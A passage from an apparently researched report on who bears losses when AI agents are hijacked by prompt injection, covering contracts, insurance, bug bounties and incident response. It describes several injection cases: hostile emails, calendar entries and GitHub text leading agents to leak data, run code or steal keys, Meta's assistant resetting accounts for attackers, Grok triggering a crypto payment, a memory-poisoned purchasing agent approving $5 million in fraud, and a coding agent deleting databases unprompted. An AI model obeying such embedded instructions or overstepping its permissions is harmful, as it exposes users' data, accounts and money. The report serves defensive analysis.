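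German law is stricter, and its courts review standard terms even between businesses. They generally reject clauses that limit liability for gross negligence or set a very low cap on liability for breaching a contract's essential duties, and then apply the ordinary law with no cap. If the retailer and the software firm are both German, the firm's €24,000 cap might be invalid while Anthropic's cap, under Irish law, remains valid. The firm could then owe the retailer the full €4 million and recover at most €60,000 from Anthropic.

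The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, may help some European customers. It makes certain unfair terms non-binding when one company imposes them on another, including terms that exclude liability for gross negligence. But it covers only terms about data access, data use and related duties. It is doubtful that a vendor breaches such a duty when its model follows instructions in a hostile email.

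### Open-weight licences

A software firm can avoid the providers' business terms by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but it then has almost nobody to claim against. Many such models are released under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Under it, contributors provide the work "as is" and are not liable for damages unless they have accepted liability in writing or the law requires it, for example after deliberate or grossly negligent acts. A cap based on fees would have the same effect, because the firm paid none.

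The firm also takes over the provider's work of filtering incoming text, following new attacks, and retraining or replacing the model when a better one appears. If the firm has to compensate someone in Europe for a defect in the model, it may have no solvent company to recover the money from.

In exchange, the firm gains control that a customer of a closed model lacks. Nobody can change the model without the firm's knowledge, so its attack tests remain valid until it decides to update or attackers find better methods. It can test as aggressively as it likes without breaching a provider's rules on safeguards. The licence also lets anyone who redistributes the model sell a warranty or indemnity with it, provided they do so only on their own behalf. A hosting company could therefore compete by accepting some of the risk, although Google Cloud disclaims liability for the open models it offers.

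## Negotiating and insuring the remainder

If the retailer's agent exposed the whole customer database, the loss would be €4 million, and the retailer could recover at most €24,000 under its standard contract with the software firm. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that customers often bear the risk of an agent's actions under technology contracts written for passive software. A shop that pays €2,000 a month can't expect a model provider to rewrite its terms. It has more influence over the software firm, which has only 20 shops as customers, and it can try to insure against losses that no supplier will cover.

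### What buyers obtain

Common Paper publishes free standard software contracts and can see which terms companies change before they sign. Its *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 16,140 signed agreements, mostly under American law. Of the cloud software agreements, 96% cap liability at the fees paid.

| Share of cloud software agreements | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cap for privacy or security breaches | 4.6% | 3.8% |
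| Supplier must hold cyber insurance | 9% | 12% |
| Negotiated change to the AI terms | under 4% | 20% |

A retailer that wants a higher cap for security incidents is therefore asking for a term that about one buyer in 26 gets. The share of agreements with unlimited liability for some claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year, but those claims are mostly for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fraud, which a successful prompt injection seldom involves. Some of the new AI terms also favour suppliers, for example by making the customer solely responsible for output. The figures cover only companies that use Common Paper's templates, and model providers' own contracts may be harder to change.

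### Promises about access

Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) recommends borrowing from outsourcing contracts. The contract would list what the agent may do and when it must stop for a person's approval. The supplier would warrant that the agent stays within those limits, and would indemnify the customer against third-party claims if it exceeds them.

This warranty suits prompt injection if ordinary code can enforce the limits. The software firm can promise that the agent cannot open a stranger's order, but not that the model will never obey a hostile email. Mayer Brown expects suppliers to accept the warranty more readily when the contract defines the limits precisely. A precise list also protects the software firm if the retailer later complains about something not on it.

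Mayer Brown suggests excusing the supplier when the customer provided faulty data or its staff approved the action. Both exceptions need narrowing. The hostile email arrives in the retailer's inbox, so the supplier could call it faulty customer data unless the contract says that messages from outsiders don't count. If staff approve replies as carelessly as the testers in Anthropic's study approved commands, the second exception would cancel most of the indemnity.

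### Test results, new versions and help afterwards

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are written for public bodies, but Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* describes them as useful to private buyers too. Under the clauses, the supplier tests the system against thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's own environment on request, and hands over the records. The buyer may audit the supplier every year and after any substantial modification, and can opt for live access to the logs.

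The supplier also indemnifies the buyer against third-party claims over infringed data protection rights. This indemnity goes well beyond the copyright indemnities that model providers offer. It would cover the lamp customer's GDPR claim, but not the cost of notifying 2 million people. The clauses require the residual risk to be acceptable "in the supplier's judgement", although much of that risk falls on the buyer, so the retailer should change that phrase before using them.

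A new model version can invalidate earlier test results, so the retailer needs notice of the change. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, reports that buyers request 60 days' notice of a new AI system and suppliers object to the delay. The guide proposes keeping the 60 days for changes that involve customer data and allowing 30 for less critical ones. The software firm can't give more notice than it gets from the model provider, but it can agree to run test attacks on its agent with the new version first and share the results.

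ThoughtRiver also proposes letting customers leave with a refund if a system falls more than about 10% short of its documented performance and the supplier doesn't correct this within 30 days. That margin is too small for attack success rates, because reliably telling a rate of 1.1% from one of 1% would take roughly 60,000 attempts. A tenfold rise is much easier to detect. In 1,000 attempts, a rate of 0.1% produces about one success and a rate of 1% about ten, so the contract could let the retailer refuse the new version, or leave, if five or more attempts succeed.

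A few months' overlap between the old and new versions is a more realistic request than an open-ended right to stay on the old one, because the model provider may withdraw it and attackers keep learning how to defeat it. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) notes that exit terms often get too little attention until a customer wants to change vendors. These terms should cover the return of data and help with the move.

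ThoughtRiver's compromise gives the supplier 24 hours to report a security breach. The supplier pays for repairs if it was negligent or broke the contract, and the parties share the cost of incidents outside its reasonable control. An injection that succeeds despite sound controls fits that last category well, and the supplier may prefer an agreed share to an argument about fault. Mayer Brown adds that the supplier should keep legible logs of the agent's decisions and give the customer a right to audit them.

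The *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency contains clauses on incident notices and a "circuit breaker" for disengaging the system. Under the template, terms that a buyer's staff accept by clicking "I agree" are unenforceable. Without such a rule, an employee could accidentally give up protections the retailer had negotiated.

### A cap the supplier can pay

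A cap of five times the annual fees would raise the retailer's maximum claim from €24,000 to €120,000, which is 3% of the loss and more than the software firm's €100,000 in assets. A higher cap helps little unless the supplier has insurance to cover it. The retailer could ask the firm to carry a €4 million policy and accept a cap of the same amount for failed access controls. The firm might agree because its insurer would pay, although it would pass the premium on in its prices.

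Even this may not cover the shops' losses, because the same coding error would probably affect all 20 and insurers usually set one limit for all claims in a year. A €4 million limit divided among 20 shops is €200,000 each, or 5% of each shop's loss.

The retailer should also cap what it could owe the firm. If the firm insists on a cap for itself, it has little ground for refusing the retailer one. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that the contract-data company TermScout found 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability but only 38% cap the customer's.

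### Exclusions in general liability policies

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property, or causes certain other harms, such as libel. These policies used not to mention AI, so they may have covered AI losses by default. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury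 and property damage under the insurance businesses buy for their products and completed work. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers any trained system able to create content or responses, including a support agent.

Insurers decide whether to add these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption, though some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. He argued that without exclusions some underwriters might refuse to offer coverage at all.

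For an American shop, the exclusions matter most in the worst case, when a violent former partner uses a leaked address to find and injure a customer. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) applies to injury "arising out of" generative AI, and American courts often read that phrase broadly. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury, so the shop might have no coverage under either policy.

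The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. A software firm would probably rely on that insurance to pay its customers' claims, so the retailer should read the exclusions in the firm's policy, which a certificate of insurance may not list.

### How cyber policies treat a hijacked agent

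Cyber insurance is the more natural place for the retailer's loss. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most policies are written for losses caused by a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. An agent can cause a loss while using access that its owner deliberately gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla AI, thinks the hard cases are those with no conventional attacker. In one example, which opens Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases unprompted.

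A prompt injection is an easier case because there is an attacker, although the attacker doesn't break in. If the policy covers any unauthorised disclosure of personal data, the retailer should have a good claim. If it covers only unauthorised access to a computer system, the insurer could argue that the attacker just wrote to a public address and the agent disclosed the data using its own permissions. The retailer would answer that using someone else's agent to reach data is also unauthorised access. One sentence in the policy could settle this if the retailer has it added before buying.

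Claims Journal reports that most insurers are clarifying their cyber policies rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for example, still covers conventional cyber incidents that AI has contributed to. But some insurers may classify a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. A hijacked agent should not count as acting as designed, though an insurer might argue that it does, because models follow the text they are given.

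### Policies made for AI

Several companies now sell cover specifically for AI. Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re's AiSure and AXA XL as covering risks such as model underperformance, false output and intellectual property claims. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents. It covers scenarios outside standard cyber and general liability policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*. CFC put its explicit AI cover in its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*), so that cover wouldn't help the retailer with a leaked address.

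Other insurers combine cover with checks on the agent. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million to monitor customers' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable became the first coding-agent platform certified under AIUC-1, a standard whose certification comes with underwriting at the Lloyd's insurance market. Certification gives a buyer independent evidence about the agent, but a new model version can make that evidence out of date.

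Insurers have good reason to inspect agents. Suppose an insurer pays out 60 cents in claims for every euro it collects. To cover a €4 million breach for a shop whose agent has wide access and the better model, it must charge about €630,000 a year. For a shop whose agent has narrow access, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bug that defeats the access limits, the premium is about €630, before any minimum. If the insurer charged both shops the same, it would soon have only customers with wide access.

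### One attack, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because an insurer with many customers can then predict its total payments. Suppose $n$ shops each have a probability $p$ of a breach in a year, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two shops' breaches. The standard deviation of the number of breaches is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

If 1,000 shops each have a 9.5% chance of a breach in a year, the insurer expects 95 breaches whatever the correlation between them. The standard deviation is about 9 if breaches are independent, but about 93 if the correlation is only 0.1. A year with 250 breaches would be practically impossible if they are independent, but might come every decade or two with a correlation of 0.1. Such a year would cost €1 billion, against premiums of about €630 million.

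Selling more policies doesn't solve this, because the standard deviation per shop approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)\rho}$ rather than zero as $n$ grows. The insurer has to hold money for a bad year, buy reinsurance, or limit what it covers. Insuring customers who use different models would help somewhat, although an attack written for one model sometimes works on others.

Jenny Soubra of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Claims Journal that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for events in which one model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Lloyd's set a precedent in 2023, when it began requiring cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks that cripple a country. An exclusion for shared-model losses would be harsh on the retailer, because its software firm would also be least able to pay after a mass attack. A buyer who can't have the exclusion removed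 should at least find out how many victims would trigger it.

### Pools, state backstops and compulsory cover

If private insurers exclude mass attacks, companies that use the same models could cover one another. American nuclear operators do something similar under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each buys private insurance for its own site, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared pool. An AI pool could draw on model providers, whose products create the shared weakness. As with a compensation fund, contributions would have to depend on what each company's agents can access. Inspecting 100,000 deployments would also be much harder than inspecting dozens of reactors.

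Governments can also agree to cover part of insurers' losses, as the United States did for large acts of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The Biden administration promised in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy to explore a similar backstop for cyber insurance, but left office without creating one. The main objection is that taxpayers would subsidise risky products. Trout (2024) tries to address this in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* by proposing a compulsory government scheme that would charge AI developers according to their risk. The scheme is designed for catastrophes and would estimate risk by surveying experts, which would be cumbersome for ordinary data leaks.

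Compulsory insurance would protect people when a supplier can't pay damages. The European Parliament's 2020 resolution proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI to hold liability insurance, and it opposed using public money to fill gaps in the insurance market. A similar duty on software firms would help the retailer's customers more than a higher liability cap in a contract they never signed. But insurers would then decide who may sell software, and with few past claims to go on, they might refuse small firms or charge them too much. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by basing the required cover on the number of people whose data an agent can access, so that a firm that tightly limits its agents' access would need only a small policy.

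### What the retailer keeps, passes on and insures

The retailer first spends €20,000 a year on narrowing its agent's access, because this reduces the loss more than any contract or insurance policy would, and then divides the remaining loss.

| Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent refunds, at most €200 each | Retailer, since they fall below any likely deductible |
| Lost custom after a breach | Mostly the retailer |
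| Database exposed because the access code failed | Software firm and its insurer up to the agreed cap, then the retailer's cyber policy |
| Database exposed because the retailer insisted on wider access | Retailer's cyber policy, if the retailer told its insurer about the change |
| Physical injury after a leak | Retailer's general liability policy, if it has no AI exclusion |

The model provider bears almost none of this. The software firm passes on notice of new versions and the results of attack tests to the retailer, which help the retailer decide whether to keep using the agent.

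The retailer's own cyber policy needs a €4 million limit, because the firm's policy might have to cover claims from 20 shops at once. The retailer's policy will cost much more than the expected loss, but a single breach could close the business. The retailer should also check that its contract with the firm doesn't waive claims that its insurer expects to take over after paying.

The company with the fraud agent has less choice, since it can't narrow the agent's access. It can afford a premium of about €630,000, because the agent saves €5 million a year. But if the policy excluded mass attacks, the company would still be exposed to a €4 million loss that it can't cheaply prevent.

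## Fixing, reporting and paying after a successful attack

Contracts and insurance policies settle in advance who should pay, but anyone making a claim under them has to show what went wrong. The companies in the retailer's chain would also have to stop the attack, repair what they can and warn the people affected. Attacks on vendors' own products in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how companies do this, and the vendors' bug bounty rules show which attacks they consider theirs to fix.

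### What vendors accept as their own bug

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in a company's products. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, reported a 540% rise in prompt injection findings in 2025, according to tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026).

Google's AI bug bounty seems to reward prompt injections only for what they achieve. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, because Google thinks a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with a model's content. Yet the bounty pays for attacks that leak a victim's data or change their account. One qualifying example in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

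Microsoft also rates injections by their effect. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click. According to rules Microsoft published earlier, its Copilot bounty has paid only for flaws with one of those ratings that researchers could reproduce on the latest version.

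In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It accepts cases where an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some, such as those involving biological risks.

Anthropic limits its public bounty to its infrastructure and code, and asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic pays $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

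OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but it leaves out much of the residual risk. An email that works 1% of the time would not qualify, although an attacker who sent it to 1,000 inboxes could expect to hijack ten agents. The rare attack that works nearly every time does qualify, even though a low average success rate can hide it.

These bounty programmes mainly cover the vendors' own products. If a hostile email hijacks the retailer's agent, the flaw would fall under the software firm's programme, but a firm with €100,000 in assets probably doesn't have one.

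### Whether an injection is itself a vulnerability

The security researcher Joseph Thacker argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application lets a hijacked model do. If an assistant that reads email can also send it without approval, the unapproved sending is the bug, and the developer can fix it. Thacker wants researchers to name that bug in their reports. Otherwise, bounty managers treat different flaws as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. This affects what researchers earn. Anthropic, for example, pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

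Thacker makes an exception for applications whose whole product is their judgement. If planted text makes an AI tool overlook a real threat in security logs, only a person checking every log could catch the mistake, which would defeat the tool's purpose. The company with the fraud agent faces this problem, because a fraudster could plant text in an order to make the agent treat the order as genuine. Here Thacker would call the injection itself the vulnerability and have the company reduce the risk and accept what remains.

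mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* objects to reporting each successful injection privately to the vendor. Blocking one text protects hardly anyone, because researchers soon find another, and calling the problem "fixed" misleads users about the risk. The post would treat injections like malware, which defenders share openly, and keep private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture.

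The comparison with malware is only partly right. Nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. But defenders can share a malicious file's digital fingerprint without sharing the file. An injection has no useful fingerprint, because rewording changes it, and publishing the text helps other attackers. It seems better to publish what the attack achieved and against which product and version, but leave out the wording.

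For the retailer's agent, Thacker and mbgsec would both focus on the design that let one customer's details reach another. The software firm owns that design. The fraud agent's weakness is mostly in the model, and the model provider's bug bounty program may not accept a report of it.

### EchoLeak and the flaws that followed

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. A stranger could send an email that made Copilot leak data from the recipient's session, without the recipient clicking anything. Researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft rated it critical and gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software flaws that security tools use to warn affected companies.

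Several of Microsoft's controls failed one after another, including its injection filter and its rule for removing suspicious links. Windows Central reported that the default configuration exposed users, though Microsoft said no attacker had obtained sensitive data. According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The repair took about four months, and as far as anyone knows, Microsoft bore the whole cost.

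The division worked because Microsoft ran the product and could change every control that had failed. But the weakness behind the flaw remained. Researchers later found another attack, called Reprompt, on the consumer version of Copilot. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that Microsoft had patched it and that Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a further chain of three flaws, which Microsoft also patched. Each repair seems to have closed particular routes to the data, as expected when nobody can repair the model.

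### A flaw that Anthropic declined to fix

Claude Desktop Extensions are add-ons that connect Anthropic's Claude to programs on a user's computer. In February 2026 LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* showed that a calendar entry could lead Claude to run an attacker's code when the user asked for help with recent calendar events. LayerX, which sells browser security, gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and blamed the lack of any fixed barrier between low-risk sources, such as a calendar, and tools that can run code.

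According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has allowed the tools to run without permission prompts, and compared the extensions to any other third-party software. Roy Paz of LayerX replied that such tools are useful only with deep access, and that AI companies then disclaim responsibility for the result.

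Anthropic is right that users control the permissions, and a user who gave a program full access to a computer would normally bear the consequences. But Anthropic distributes the extensions through its own marketplace, and Claude selects which tools to combine. Few users would guess that letting Claude read a calendar and, separately, run code lets a calendar entry trigger code. Anthropic could add a barrier between the two for all users. As of LayerX's report, nobody had changed anything, and the roughly 10,000 users were still at risk. LayerX reported no victims.

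### Rewards without public warnings

The researcher Aonan Guan hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub by placing instructions in text that the agents read on GitHub, where strangers can often post. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Guan could steal access keys in each case. The model followed hostile text, and the application gave it access to valuable keys.

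Anthropic received the report in October 2025, rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100 in November. It also expanded the security advice in its documentation. GitHub first called the finding a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so companies still running older versions may never learn that they are exposed.

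Telling customers about the flaw is useful even without a patch, because they can remove the agent's access to the keys. The companies could fairly say that no established system exists for announcing weaknesses of this kind, and that a CVE number implies a patch. Updating the documentation transfers the risk to customers, which is fair only if they read the new version.

### Meta's support assistant

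The case most like the retailer's involved real attackers. In March 2026 Meta gave its AI support assistant the power to reset Instagram passwords. Attackers asked it to send the reset for someone else's account to their own address, and it did. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the attacks began around 17 April and affected at least 20,225 people. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the hackers' claim that the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication.

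Meta told regulators that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed separate code that should have compared the address with the one on file. It also said that some of its "internal backend checks failed", as Gizmodo reported. In Thacker's terms, Meta is right that the flaw was in ordinary code. But Meta built and connected both parts, so the distinction makes no difference to the account holders. It would matter a good deal if one company had supplied the assistant and another the password system.

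Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and notified Nebraska's attorney general five days later, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026). A spokesperson said on 1 June that Meta had fixed it, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Meta then switched the chatbot off and removed its ability to reset accounts. It restored users' access, but the account holders bore the initial loss, and criminals had reportedly sold some of the accounts.

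SecurityWeek reports that there may have been fewer than 20,225 victims, because some of the people Meta counted may have reset their own passwords. Even a company that controls every layer can struggle to determine afterwards which requests came from attackers.

### A wallet that neither company controlled

In May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to xAI's chatbot Grok, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr, a service that carries out transactions on instructions posted to the social network X, had automatically created the wallet for Grok's account. The attacker got Grok to post a message that Bankr treated as a payment order.

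CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports Bankr's explanation that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's controlled the wallet. The safeguard that failed was therefore in the connection between the two products. A chatbot that answers strangers in public can't safely be allowed to spend money, whoever makes it. Bankr could have refused payment orders that arrived as public replies, and TodayOnChain reports that it did so after the attack.

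Bankr said 80% of the money came back, which would leave a loss of $30,000 to $40,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the remaining 20% as disputed. A group representing holders of the cryptocurrency says the attacker offered to return the money only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details. The recovery therefore resulted more from identifying the thief than from any agreement about who was responsible.

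### How far these cases generalise

These five cases can't show how often attacks succeed. Researchers found three of them, with no known victims. Companies rarely publish attacks they discovered and contained themselves, and some hijacked agents have presumably gone unnoticed.

In all five cases, a control outside the model could have prevented or greatly reduced the harm. This fits the earlier estimate for the retailer, but the selection of cases exaggerates how much such controls help. Bounties pay for attacks that reach data or accounts, so researchers look for applications with weak controls. Failures of judgement, like those that threaten the fraud agent, earn researchers less and are harder to demonstrate.

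The cases are also less informative about long supply chains, because Microsoft and Meta could each repair the whole product, whereas the retailer's chain has four companies. Only the Bankr case shows two companies sharing a failure. The cases do show that vendors may decline responsibility for a serious flaw or fix one without telling customers, so the retailer should plan for both.

### The first day at the retailer

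Suppose the retailer's staff find that the agent followed instructions hidden in a stranger's email and sent the stranger a customer's name and address. Nobody knows yet whether the agent has leaked one record or 2 million.

The retailer's staff should stop the agent from sending replies and looking up orders, and answer emails themselves in the meantime. They should also search the inbox for similar messages, since an attacker who has found a working email will probably send it again. Restarting the agent with a new line in its instructions would not be enough, because the next malicious email may work despite it.

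The software firm then preserves the evidence before anyone changes the system. It needs the complete text that reached the model, including the firm's own instructions as well as the email. It also needs the model's output, every tool call and its result, the filter's result, the agent's permissions at the time, and the version of the model that answered. That model may not be the one the customer chose, as Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 showed. Model and platform providers often delete customers' records after 30 days or less, and some customers arrange for them to keep none, so the firm should ask both providers in writing to keep whatever they have.

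These records will contain customers' personal data. The retailer should restrict access to them and delete them once any claims are over.

### Finding the layer that failed

| Possible fault | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The permission list gave the agent access it didn't need, and a change log shows who asked for it |
| Application | A tool accepts a forbidden request that an engineer sends directly, with no model involved |
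| Filter | Its log shows that it passed the email, or never received it |
| Model | On the same tests, the recorded version does much worse than its published results or than the previous version |

The engineers should test the application first, because that test gives a definite answer. An engineer can ask the lookup tool for a stranger's order by hand. If the tool returns the order in violation of its design, one attempt proves the fault, however the model behaved. A limit that exists only in text the model reads also counts as an application fault. The Next Web recounts a case in which attackers altered the memory of a purchasing agent with a $10,000 limit so that it treated its limit as $500,000. It approved $5 million in fraudulent orders.

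The model is much harder to test because it chooses among likely next words partly at random, so the same email may succeed once and then fail. If the email works 1% of the time, the firm would need about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A provider that replays the email ten times and reports that it "could not reproduce" the problem has shown very little. Turning off the randomness helps, but answers from shared servers can still vary slightly.

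A successful replay can also mislead. Suppose one hostile email in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The attack success rate is 1%, as the provider might have published, yet anyone who replays the email that worked will see it succeed every time. The firm picked that email because it had succeeded, so the replay doesn't show that the published rate was wrong. To show that the model was worse than promised, the firm has to run a whole set of attacks on the version involved in the incident, while the provider still offers it.

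The agent can give a plausible explanation of why it obeyed the attacker, but this isn't evidence, because the explanation is newly generated text and not a record of what happened. Even a well-documented model failure doesn't prove that anyone was at fault, so the investigation may only establish that the loss was part of the residual risk.

### Whom to tell, and by when

The investigation may take weeks, but the legal deadlines start sooner.

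| Law | Who reports to whom | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Software firm to retailer | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | Retailer to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR | Retailer to the people affected | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to the authorities, if attackers are exploiting a vulnerability | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |
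| AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Provider to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The retailer becomes "aware" of the breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data have leaked, and the agent's reply is probably enough to establish that. It can send the authority what it knows and add the rest later, so it has no reason to wait until the companies agree on the cause. The retailer should probably also tell the customer, because the address went to someone who tricked the agent into revealing it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches, so the retailer should check which rule is in force.

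The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the software firm only if the agent counts as a product, as installed software probably would. If it does, the firm must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and what they can do about it, which could mean warning its other shops. The AI Act's deadline probably won't apply, since the agent is unlikely to be high-risk.

Meta told American state authorities five days after discovering the problem. According to ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), Meta planned to notify affected users on 19 June, nearly three weeks after the discovery, though Instagram had already sent some of them password-reset notices. If the retailer took five days to report, it would miss the GDPR deadline unless it could justify the delay.

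### Claiming the money back

The retailer should tell its insurer on the first day. Many cyber policies require prompt notice, and some require the insurer's approval before the policyholder hires investigators or lawyers. The retailer should also send the software firm a formal notice of claim, even while the two are cooperating on the repair, because the contract may set a time limit for claims.

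The retailer then records staff time, letters to customers, legal advice, compensation and any other costs separately, since contracts and policies may cover only some of them. Customers with a claim under data protection law can take it straight to the retailer, and shouldn't have to wait for the companies to settle their dispute.

If the test of the lookup tool shows an application fault, the retailer has a strong claim against the firm, up to the firm's liability cap. If the retailer had insisted on wider access, the change log will record that, and the retailer will have to rely on its own insurance policy. A claim against the model provider would probably cost more than it recovered. The retailer would do better to ask the provider to train against the attack and to check whether the same message has reached other customers, which nobody else in the chain can do.

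### Signs of a bad division

One bad sign is that every company can plausibly say the problem belongs to another. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* describes researchers who reported flaws in several AI tools and heard from almost every vendor that it was not their problem. It can also be hard to find the right place to send a report. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a security company that first contacted GitHub on 9 July 2025 and got its report to the right place, at Microsoft, on 6 August. Microsoft then decided that the flaw was not a security issue because an existing feature should prevent the attack. The retailer could check for such problems in advance by sending its suppliers a report of an invented incident and seeing who replies.

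Missing logs are another problem. In the Bankr case, the attacker deleted their X profile, but the public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers still showed where the money went. An email agent leaves no such public record. If the software firm assumes that the platform keeps the model's inputs, but the platform deletes them after a week, it may be impossible to attribute a leak discovered a month later to anyone. The retailer would then have trouble proving to the data protection authority that its security had been adequate.

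A division of responsibility can also fail after a successful repair, if the fix doesn't reach other products built on the same model. Meta said it was checking its other chatbots for the flaw in its support assistant, which it could do because it owned them all. A model provider can't inspect the agents that thousands of software firms have built, and without a public advisory those firms may not know to check them. The software firm can at least repair its other 19 shops' agents on the same day as the retailer's, and each contract could require this.
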